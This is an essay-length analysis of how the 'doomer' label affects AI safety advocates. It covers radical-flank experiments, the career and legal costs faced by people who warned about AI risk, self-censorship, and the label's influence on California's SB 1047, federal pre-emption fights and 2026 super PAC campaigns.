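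In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) thinks worrying about respectability misdiagnoses the problem. He says most people and policymakers have never heard the argument about extinction, let alone rejected it. That was more plausible when he wrote it in February 2026 than after Coxon's thread. Hearing the argument may also not be enough. A European politician told PauseAI that she agreed with the group but couldn't act without public support.

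No published experiment seems to have compared a frank and a moderate version of the same warning from the same speaker. Coxon's warning is the closest case, and it offers evidence for both approaches. By speaking plainly, he reached more people than any moderate had and alarmed senators on the left and right, but within a week the president was calling the danger a hoax.

An advocate who worries about both jobs and extinction can use moderate wording honestly, by starting with jobs. If she cares only about extinction and tells a senator that she is there about jobs, she is misleading him. Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy openly. But a parent who signs a petition about chatbots might still feel used if she later learns that its organisers mainly wanted to prevent human extinction, and opponents who already speak of a conspiracy would be eager to tell her.

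### Do radicals help moderates?

Some advocates think they don't all need to agree on tone, because blunt advocates make moderate ones look reasonable. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the idea in two experiments with 2,772 Americans, one about animal rights and one about climate change.

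Participants first read about a group whose aims and methods were either moderate or radical. When the methods were radical, animal rights activists drenched meat trucks in blood and entrails, and climate activists threw stones at the cars of oil company staff. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

People who had read about radical methods supported the moderate group slightly more. Support for that group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69 to 73 out of 100 in the climate experiment. Each gain is about 0.14 standard deviations. Support for the radical group fell by more than this, from 3.94 to 2.99 in the animal rights experiment.

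Radical aims made no measurable difference to support for the moderate group. Support was no higher when the other group wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year than when it wanted to phase them out of cars and buildings over 15 years. Eliezer Yudkowsky has radical aims, but he pursues them by writing books and giving interviews. On this evidence, his demand for a worldwide halt doesn't make Yoshua Bengio's proposals any more popular. Only tactics like throwing stones would do that, and the reasons against using them are stronger than this benefit.

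Later research is less encouraging for moderates. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two more experiments, one on protests about a British university's catering and one on protests about fracking in the United States. In the first, a violent flank increased support for the moderates. In the second, the main effect was a loss of support for the violent group. The paper also reviews research on real protests, where the results are just as mixed. Conservatives near a mixture of peaceful and violent Black Lives Matter protests seemed more supportive of the movement's main goals, but Green parties lost votes where environmental saboteurs had been active, and a riot in Barcelona reduced support for the movement behind it.

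Protesters can also be disruptive without being violent. In British polls before and after Just Stop Oil's protests on the M25 motorway, support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. But people who had little sympathy for moderate environmentalists tended to turn against climate policies.

Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit to moderates could shrink, or even become a harm, if opponents convince the public that moderates and radicals are one group. Opponents of AI safety tried this after the attack on Sam Altman's house by blaming "the Doomers" in general. PauseAI and Stop AI have tried to distinguish moderates from radicals by condemning violence, both after that attack and when an alleged threat from a Stop AI activist sent OpenAI's offices into lockdown. The label makes that distinction harder to maintain because newspapers have used "doomer"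 for both Bengio and the man accused of throwing the petrol bomb at Altman's house.

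## What does it cost a person to be known as an AI safety advocate?

Yoshua Bengio must dislike sharing the label "doomer" with a man accused of attempted murder, but it hasn't obviously harmed him. He was famous long before anyone called him that. A doctoral student who needs references, or an engineer whose savings are mostly shares in her employer, has more to lose by speaking up.

Advocates have described ridicule from colleagues, financial threats, legal demands and attacks on their character. Contracts, legal papers and published attacks document some of these harms. Others rest on testimony from people who say they experienced or witnessed them. The rest are conjecture about what would happen to someone who spoke out. The claim that warning about extinction ruins academic careers is mostly conjecture. The best-documented financial and legal threats all come from OpenAI.

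### What colleagues think

Safety researchers had to fight for a place in machine learning. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, recalls that when its author began a doctorate, the field was still "setting itself up as a legitimate research area". The author had hoped colleagues would have a change of heart. Instead, large language models arrived and made the problems that safety researchers had been describing hard to ignore.

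*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) catalogues the kinds of objections that colleagues used to raise against AI safety research. Some argued that many leading safety researchers don't write code and so aren't qualified to judge. Others wanted everyone to keep quiet because talk of danger might invite regulation, or scare off funders and bring on another "AI winter", a period when funding for AI research falls sharply. Anyone who believes that has a reason to resent a colleague who speaks up, because they think her warning puts everyone's grants at risk.

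The jibe about code may be partly true. In his 2025 survey, Field found that safety researchers were slightly less familiar than other respondents with ordinary machine-learning concepts, although only about ten safety researchers took part. The jibe is still a poor argument, because people can understand the danger of a pandemic without working in a laboratory.

The best recent evidence about professional standing comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). In August and September 2025, the researchers interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere who work on AI about the "intelligence explosion", a scenario in which AI designs better AI, which then designs even better AI, faster each time. One doctoral student said anyone who raises the idea in academic circles risks being "derided for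 being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at a leading AI company said academics feel they can't discuss it or they will "lose funding or something". Staff at AI companies, by contrast, said their leaders raised such worries themselves and encouraged everyone to think about them.

This evidence consists of a few interview remarks. The one about funding came from someone describing universities from outside, and neither speaker named anyone who had lost a grant. Of the 182 people the researchers invited, 25 accepted, many of them found through personal contacts. The interviews also weren't about safety advocates. Plenty of AI enthusiasts believe in an intelligence explosion too, so a professor who laughs at the idea may be laughing at hype rather than at safety advocates. Another professor said academics are sceptical by habit, because "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know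 enough".

Other evidence suggests that academics are more indifferent than hostile. Few of the researchers in Field's survey thought that safety work wastes time. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* reports that most academics will accept the problem as relevant if someone explains it reasonably well, but that accepting it is very different from changing careers over it. They tended to take papers seriously, even ones that no journal had reviewed, but not blog posts. People are usually polite in person, so these conversations may understate academics' hostility.

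Safety researchers also chose some of their isolation. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they built their own intellectual community outside universities, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. Someone who publishes on internet forums and works for a nonprofit will have few admirers in academia, even if nobody objects to her views.

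No one seems to have published a survey of machine-learning researchers on whether they would hire, fund or write a paper with a colleague who warns about extinction.

### The price of leaving OpenAI

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that the promise lasted for life and that people who signed could not mention it. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, shares in the company they had already earned.

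Daniel Kokotajlo refused, risking $2 million in equity that he said made up around 85 percent of his family's wealth. After Piper's article, Sam Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

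The documents prove that the threat was made, although the threatened loss never happened. A threat can still work without being carried out. Some people signed, and because the agreement itself was secret, outsiders who noticed that former employees rarely complained could not know why, and the silence looked like contentment.

The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter asking for the right to warn the public and for protection from retaliation. They said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, the South China Morning Post reported in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and building a dangerous AI system was generally legal.

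At least one person says he lost his job for raising a concern. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said a major reason was a memo he had sent to the board about weak security, while the company said he had leaked information and his security concerns played no part. Outsiders can't tell who is right. The dismissal didn't leave him poor. He then wrote *Situational Awareness* and started an investment fund, which was managing more than $1.5 billion about a year later.

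### The subpoenas

In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at a small nonprofit called Encode, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his door one evening with a subpoena from OpenAI. The subpoena required him to hand over his private messages about a California AI safety law that Encode had campaigned for, and about OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional company. Calvin believed OpenAI was trying to intimidate its critics.

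At the time, Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing to stop its restructuring, and Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was behind the groups that opposed it and whether Musk was paying them. He called this a normal step in litigation. Encode said it had received no money from Musk.

Kwon's explanation is reasonable for Encode, since a company may fairly ask who is funding an organisation that has joined a case against it. It is less convincing for the Midas Project, which had not joined Musk's case. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk wasn't paying him. OpenAI instead asked for what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. He later said insurers had turned his group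 down because of the subpoena, which is a serious problem for a group that accuses rich companies of breaking promises. The episode also gives Johnston a further stake in his study of the backlash against AI safety.

The subpoenas are documented, but the claim that OpenAI meant to frighten people is conjecture. Some of its own staff were uneasy, though. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", calling the remark "possibly a risk to my whole career". He was still working at OpenAI the following July.

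### What critics said about Jacob Coxon

Critics published attacks on Jacob Coxon in September 2026. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, wrote that he had reportedly worked at Anthropic for "a grand total of about six weeks", or a few months at most. She called apocalyptic announcements a proven way for the industry to build hype. Three days later, Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, gave almost the opposite account in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). He described Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who had joined the industry with his mind made up, then picked his moment to go public with help from effective altruists.

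One critic thought Coxon was too new to know much, and the other thought he had held his views for too long. Both criticisms gave readers a reason to ignore him without considering what he had said.

*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that Coxon spent four months at Anthropic after working much longer at OpenAI. Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before any of their shares vest, so he left two months before he could receive any. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could gain if Anthropic looks bad, but he accused OpenAI too.

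Goertzel has a fair point about how the press told the story. If Coxon already feared AI before he took these jobs, the work didn't convert him, and his fear is weaker evidence about what he saw there. Goertzel also conceded that the fear seemed heartfelt. The best argument for discounting Coxon's testimony about Anthropic is his own statement to Mills that he hadn't seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, though he worried that it would.

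Other people who had left AI companies also came under attack. Johnston described long threads "exposing" former employees, along with tabloid articles that he thought somebody might have planted. Respectable publications used milder versions of the label, as in The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. Coxon told Mills that "the word doom is kind of silly."

How much all this harmed him is unknown. Strangers questioned his honesty in front of an enormous audience, which most people would hate. But the audience was there because of his warning, which senators were soon discussing.

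### Keeping quiet

Self-censorship means keeping a view to oneself to avoid social consequences. In the debate about AI, it can hide how common a view is, even from the people who hold it.

Suppose ten researchers in a department all privately fear that AI could cause extinction, but differ in how many colleagues must speak up before they will. The first needs none, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs all nine. The first speaks, the second follows, and soon all ten have spoken. But if the second researcher needs two colleagues to speak instead of one, nobody follows the first, who then looks like a crank even though all ten hold the same opinions as before. The sociologist Mark Granovetter developed this kind of model in the 1970s, and it explains why opinion can seem to change overnight when very few people have changed their minds.

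Johnston thinks something like this happened after Coxon resigned. He called it a "preference cascade", in which people admit to a view they already held because they see others admitting to it. From outside, this looks the same as the availability cascade that Lichtenberg suggested, in which people change their minds.

Researchers' silence about extinction is weak evidence that they privately worry about it. They may be afraid to speak, but they may also think the idea is silly or be busy. *Why They Disagree (2025)*, a study of the arguments people make about AI risk, found six speakers who blamed complacency or denial for delays in making AI safe. Part of their reasoning was that researchers censor themselves because the risks are unsettling, which would mean they fear the subject rather than their colleagues. Another speaker attributed the whole discussion of existential risk to male status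 anxiety. Both explanations are hard to check because they depend on other people's private motives.

Surveys are a better guide to what AI researchers think, because most respondents can answer without their colleagues finding out. They show that researchers are divided, not that the profession is secretly terrified. In the large surveys, many researchers gave extinction or something as bad at least a 10 percent chance. But Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which discusses a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, answers its title question with "our survey suggests not". Both findings could be right, since a person can give a disaster a one-in-ten chance and still spend more time worrying about something else.

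Sceptics may censor themselves too. An engineer who thinks the dangers of AI are nonsense might not say so to colleagues if the company's chief executive writes essays about those dangers.

### Speaking up in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the option of a slowdown, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools it would need. They didn't ask for the slowdown itself, though some accounts treat the statement as a demand for one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

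akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day. It had 1,134 signatures, of which 867 carried names and 267 were anonymous. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. So did Jacob Coxon, six weeks before he resigned. By 4 August there were more than 1,300 signatures, and a Democratic congressman had endorsed the statement, according to Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

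Nearly half of the thirteen people who signed the 2024 letter hid their names, compared with under a quarter of a group almost ninety times as large in July 2026. This drop may not mean that speaking had become easier, because the two groups were asking for different things. The 2024 signatories were accusing their employers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the 2026 statement, and it takes little courage to sign something that the chief executive has already signed. Surprisingly, 267 people still preferred not to be named in 2026, and nobody has asked them why.

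Most employees didn't sign the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn employee counts, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The wording also made signing easier, since it never mentions extinction. Mowshowitz thought this was the right compromise between making a strong statement and getting many people to sign it. Nate Soares of MIRI called it "softpedaling". If Soares is right, the more than one thousand people who signed did so partly because they didn't have to mention extinction.

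In September, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He still had his job in late November. That is good evidence that Anthropic tolerates such statements, but its chief executive mostly agreed with Coxon too, so we can infer little about what would happen to someone at a company whose leaders thought the danger was a hoax.

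*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release their most powerful models. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared their bosses would put profits first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

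Mills had more than two dozen sources and named none of them. They were describing secret products and criticising their managers, and people who do that in any industry tend to ask for anonymity. Their anonymity therefore doesn't show that they were afraid of being called doomers.

### What advocates gain

Being known as an AI safety advocate also has considerable benefits. Donors have funded many salaries in AI safety, and the Philadelphia Inquirer describes the result as a pipeline of talent into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Two of the movement's biggest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. A record of worrying about AI probably helps people who apply to work there.

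People who quit over safety often have another job to go to. Futrelle reported that within days of Coxon's resignation, one researcher at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind announced that they were leaving for the testing nonprofit METR. Advocacy can also bring public attention that few security engineers get. Jeffrey Ladish, who quit a security job at Anthropic in 2022 and now runs Palisade, has made a viral video with Bernie Sanders and appeared in the trailer for a documentary about AI, which has 5.8 million views on YouTube.

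Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who lead what Time called the three most cutting-edge AI labs, all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Agreeing with them would not normally make someone an outcast in the AI industry.

How much of this a person faces depends on where she lives and works, and in Berkeley the same views could even help her get a fellowship. Field and colleagues heard that people discuss an intelligence explosion freely in Silicon Valley but are sceptical of the idea in Germany and Britain. A Chinese professor told them that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, don't believe him when he brings it up.

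People who doubt the danger also get called names. Futrelle's article in The Nation had "AI Risk Deniers" in its headline, though the term is older. Field's 2025 survey cites a 2021 paper called *AI Risk Denialism* and compares scepticism about AI safety with scepticism about climate science, which he says has delayed action. "Denier" is arguably the ruder word, because it implies that someone refuses to accept what everyone can see, while "doomer" implies only that they are too gloomy. "Denier" also brings Holocaust denial to mind. The evidence that sceptics have lost jobs over being called deniers is no better than the evidence that advocates have lost jobs over being called doomers.

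### How much of this is the label's fault?

AI safety advocates would have faced many of the same consequences if nobody had used the word "doomer". One way to test this is to check whether people who were never called doomers have faced them too.

| Cost | Evidence | Who else faced it |
|---|---|---|
| Ridicule from academics | Testified | Enthusiasts who predict an intelligence explosion |
| Threat to vested shares | Documented | Anyone who left OpenAI under the old terms |
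| Loss of unvested shares | Testified | Anyone who left Anthropic within six months |
| Subpoenas | Documented | Groups that opposed OpenAI's restructuring for other reasons |
| Public attacks on motives | Documented | Most people who get into a political fight |
| Lost grants or job offers | Conjectured | Unknown |

OpenAI's exit terms applied to all departing employees, including those who thought AI was safe. Coxon would have lost his Anthropic shares if he had left after four months for reasons unrelated to AI safety. OpenAI also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity that had objected to the restructuring because of what would happen to the nonprofit's money. In all these cases, the consequences came from leaving an employer or getting in the way of a company's business.

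People who dislike doomers have faced similar consequences. Timnit Gebru, who regards talk of extinction as a distraction, lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper about the harms of language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. In February 2026, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI signed a letter against military use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The letter was not about extinction, but some people still signed anonymously, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The number of signatories later reached nearly a thousand, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported.

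The public attacks are different because the label contributes to them. Goertzel used "doomer" to explain why Coxon had resigned, and critics who call a researcher an effective altruist are telling readers which side she is on. Even without the word "doomer", though, the industry's allies would very likely have attacked Coxon and called him an alarmist instead.

An experiment with job applications could measure how much warning about extinction from AI hurts a person's job prospects, even without the "doomer" label. Researchers would send employers nearly identical CVs for machine-learning jobs. The applicant's paper would be about extinction from AI in one version, bias in hiring software in another, and making models run faster in a third. If the applicant who writes about extinction hears back less often than the one who writes about bias, employers are penalising that particular worry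 rather than criticism of AI in general. To measure the effect of the label separately, researchers could add a link to a news article about the applicant, using the word "doomer" in one version of the article and leaving it out of the other.

If 20 percent of ordinary applicants hear back, the experiment would need about 900 applications for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 15 percent. Universities don't have that many openings for researchers at any one time, so the experiment would have to rely on companies, even though people report the ridicule at universities.

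Researchers could use career records to study how breaking with an employer affects people's later careers. For several years, they could track everyone who left a large AI company and compare four groups: those who warned about extinction and criticised the company, those who only warned, those who criticised it over something else, such as copyright or military contracts, and those who left quietly. If people who only warned did as well afterwards as those who left quietly, the warning itself would not seem to harm careers. The comparison would be imperfect, because people with savings and good prospects can speak out at less risk, and they would probably have done well anyway.

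Self-censorship is harder to measure, since people who hide a view may also hide it from a pollster. Political scientists get around this with a list experiment. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half do the same with a list that adds a sensitive statement, such as "AI is likely enough to cause human extinction that companies should stop building it". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement. If only 25 percent agree when a pollster asks them directly, then up to 15 percent of the profession may be keeping quiet. Running the same comparison with the statement "The danger of extinction from AI is mostly hype" would show whether sceptics are keeping quiet too.

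## Has the label changed what lawmakers do?

Nobody has shown that calling people doomers has changed a law. Good evidence would be a lawmaker or aide saying the label affected a decision, votes shifting after opponents start using it, or a survey asking officials what they think of the people who warn them. A bill's outcome doesn't settle the question, because bills fail for many reasons, and one that passed might have been stronger if nobody had insulted its supporters.

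The label could have influenced U.S. lawmakers on several occasions since 2024. Opponents used it against a California safety bill, during Congress's attempts to stop states from regulating AI, and in the run-up to the 2026 elections.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. According to Michigan Public (2024), it would have made companies legally liable for harm their models caused and required a "kill switch" in case a system went rogue. One of the bill's sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, so opponents could easily link the bill to people who warn about extinction.

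The newsletter From the New World called the Center "Doomer-backed" and the bill "a microcosm of Doomer influence". Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism (EA) by writing "EA just doing EA things".

Opponents argued differently when they wrote to lawmakers. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called his goal of protecting Californians "laudable" but said the bill would hinder innovation and investment, weaken America's lead and put arbitrary obstacles before a competitive industry. The firm's campaign website claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) later observed that people had often treated the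 bill as a direct trade-off between innovation and regulation. Andreessen Horowitz did not use the word "doomer" in its letter, perhaps because it did not expect the word to sway a senator. But few lobbyists insult a bill's author directly, so the omission is weak evidence of what they said in private.

The bill's supporters tried not to sound like doomers. Nathan Calvin, who then worked for the Center's lobbying arm, told KQED that nobody had to find "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible to back the bill. He talked about hackers and bioweapons instead. After the bill failed, Wiener told KQED he worried that people would use AI to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon, and that "it's not science fiction at all". The stereotype may have changed how advocates argued, even if it didn't change any votes. Or both men may have thought these dangers were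 more likely or easier to explain.

The state senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024 and approved the final version by a smaller but still comfortable margin, 30 to 9, in late August. Between the two votes, the bill received hostile publicity, some of it about doomers. But Nancy Pelosi, other Democrats in Congress and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had also come out against the bill, and hundreds of start-ups had signed letters opposing it. A Democratic state senator could have changed sides for any of these reasons without ever having heard the word "doomer".

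Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He didn't mention doomers or effective altruism in his message to the senate. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve."

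Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he was not willing to publish. He objected that the bill missed dangerous small models, but that would normally be a reason to widen it. He also began his veto message by pointing out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests he was thinking about the economy.

Newsom's next decision also suggests that he was more worried about what the rules would cost companies than about who wanted them. Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, he signed another of Wiener's bills, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which drew on a report by experts he had appointed, including Li. Like SB 1047, it applies only to the largest developers, the feature he had criticised in that bill. The main difference is that it requires much less of them. They have to publish their safety plans and report serious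 incidents, but it leaves out the earlier bill's kill switch and broader liability.

The people who used the label most may not have had much influence. Scott Alexander, who was on the supporters' side of the fight, wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that Andreessen Horowitz's campaign got most of the attention on Twitter, but the firm was only one of several major opponents and perhaps not the one with the most political influence.

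### The fight over state laws

Most American AI rules come from the states, and many AI companies would like Congress to override them, which is called pre-emption. Supporters say companies can't follow fifty sets of rules, while opponents say Congress has passed so few rules of its own that pre-emption would leave almost none.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that part. The vote came four months before David Sacks coined "Doomer Industrial Complex", so the slogan can't have influenced it. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed the amendment, wanted to keep state laws that protect children online and musicians whose voices AI can copy, so the vote wasn't a victory for people who warn about advanced AI.

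In November 2025, the month of Sacks's slogan, Republican leaders tried to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill, but they gave up in early December. Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" state AI laws in court. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This NY* (Janssen, 2026) reports that the order called state laws "cumbersome" and said they hampered America in a "race with adversaries for supremacy". Eight days later New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a new state law on catastrophic risks from AI, the RAISE Act. Sacks may have hoped that his slogan would help pre-emption, but within weeks the ban had failed in Congress and New York had another law of the kind he opposed.

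The next serious attempt was a bill drafted by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that, in exchange, the leading AI companies would have had to accept audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". But AI safety advocates have wanted compulsory audits for years, and Obernolte offered them to get pre-emption, so he evidently didn't consider the doomers' ideas too disreputable to use.

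The fight was still going on at the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the privacy group EPIC had opposed every federal attempt to erase state AI laws since the executive order, arguing that neither a president nor an agency could do so.

Votes on pre-emption are also a poor guide to what lawmakers think of the people who warn about AI. Ted Cruz led support for the ten-year ban in the Senate, though he joined the 99 once it was clear he had lost. In September 2026 he called the risk from AI "scary as hell". A lawmaker who is frightened of AI can still want a single national law, and one who thinks extinction is nonsense can want states to protect children from chatbots.

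### The campaign against Alex Bores

Super PACs gave lawmakers a more concrete reason to avoid AI safety. Leading the Future, the fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed a method the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that a group raises an enormous sum, uses some of it to punish a few candidates who favour regulation, and rewards friendly candidates in both parties. Other politicians then have a reason not to support regulation, even if no one has spent money against them.

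Its first target was Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to publish a yearly account of how they manage risk and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It covers catastrophes that could injure more than 50 people, such as an AI system designing a new virus. Janssen reports that the law's sponsors had wanted fines of $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, but cut them to $1 million and $3 million to bring the law closer to California's.

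Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores before the Democratic primary in June 2026. Public First, a rival network with money from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Even by that count, the race accounted for more than two fifths of what they spent on primaries that year.

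The best-known advertisement against Bores attacked him over his past work at Palantir, not over AI safety. Palantir is a data company whose software helps the government find and deport immigrants. "ICE is powered by Bores' tech," the narrator said, referring to the immigration agency. David Wright of CNN pointed out that one of the group's own backers co-founded Palantir.

Leading the Future called Bores's views extreme, but it usually complained about who was funding his campaign. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, said that Anthropic, its investors and their "dark-money groups" were trying to send him to Congress. Bores's primary opponents repeated the charge. One of them, Jack Schlossberg, told him, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic" (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). This is good evidence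 that politicians will repeat an attack on a candidate's donors. The focus on donors also fits the foot-powder experiment, in which attacks on a scientist's motives did far more damage than attacks on his ability.

Bores lost narrowly to Micah Lasher, who had also backed the RAISE Act and wanted to halt the construction of data centres, so the result was not a clear victory for Leading the Future. "We win either way," said Brad Carson, who runs Public First. Bores's side also had nearly twice as much money, which makes the result poor evidence that money wins elections.

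In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Calvin, now at Encode, said the attacks had helped Bores, who had been polling in single digits before they began. The attacks made him nationally famous, which may have helped, but he also got $15 million of friendly advertising, and nobody can separate the two effects. The same article describes a clearer case in Utah, where the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia criticised AI super PACs throughout his campaign for the state senate and won that June.

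### Why the advertisements left out the doomers

Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found the same pattern, with the two networks' advertisements often not mentioning AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and another that called a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the Gober advertisement cost about $372,000 to air and that its closest reference to AI was a mention of investing in technology to "defeat China".

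These groups had the motive and the money to test which attacks work. If calling candidates doomers turned voters against them, the groups would probably have done it in television ads. They may have avoided the word because most voters share the worry, and it would remind them that the candidate wants to prevent AI from killing people. The industry's super PACs did use the word elsewhere, perhaps because donors and congressional staff know what it means.

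The deterrent also weakened as the year went on. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future mostly gave to candidates in safe seats. The most its affiliates spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

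Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, but it was a bad year for Republicans generally. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), no candidate was clearly winning or losing on AI alone in July, and the November results don't contradict that. The results also can't show whether the threat worked, because no count would include a state legislator who read about Bores and quietly decided not to propose a bill.

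### What lawmakers think of the warnings

No published survey seems to have asked American legislators what they think of people who warn about extinction, or whether the word "doomer" affects how they treat those people. The closest thing to testimony is a remark by Merve Hickok, who lobbies policymakers, that money has polarised them. She was also complaining that the dispute over safety leaves lawmakers with less attention for civil rights, her own cause.

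A rating of Congress gives her partial support. In September 2026 Newsweek scored every member's record on AI from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that the results were mostly mixed within both parties, except on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. If the label had turned lawmakers against AI safety along party lines, a gap should have appeared on other questions too. But the scores reflect what members had already said and done, and Trump had only begun to call the danger a hoax that month, so they are good evidence of where Congress stood before the fight became partisan but not of what came after.

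Trump's public contempt for the warnings didn't stop senior people around him from considering what to do about them, though they disagreed. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), which drew on reporting by The Atlantic, described his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as open to regulation, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the government to stay out of the way. Vice President JD Vance was suspicious of AI companies that had suddenly begun asking for rules. Salon reported that on the day of Trump's posts, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a meeting between the White House and AI executives was being arranged.

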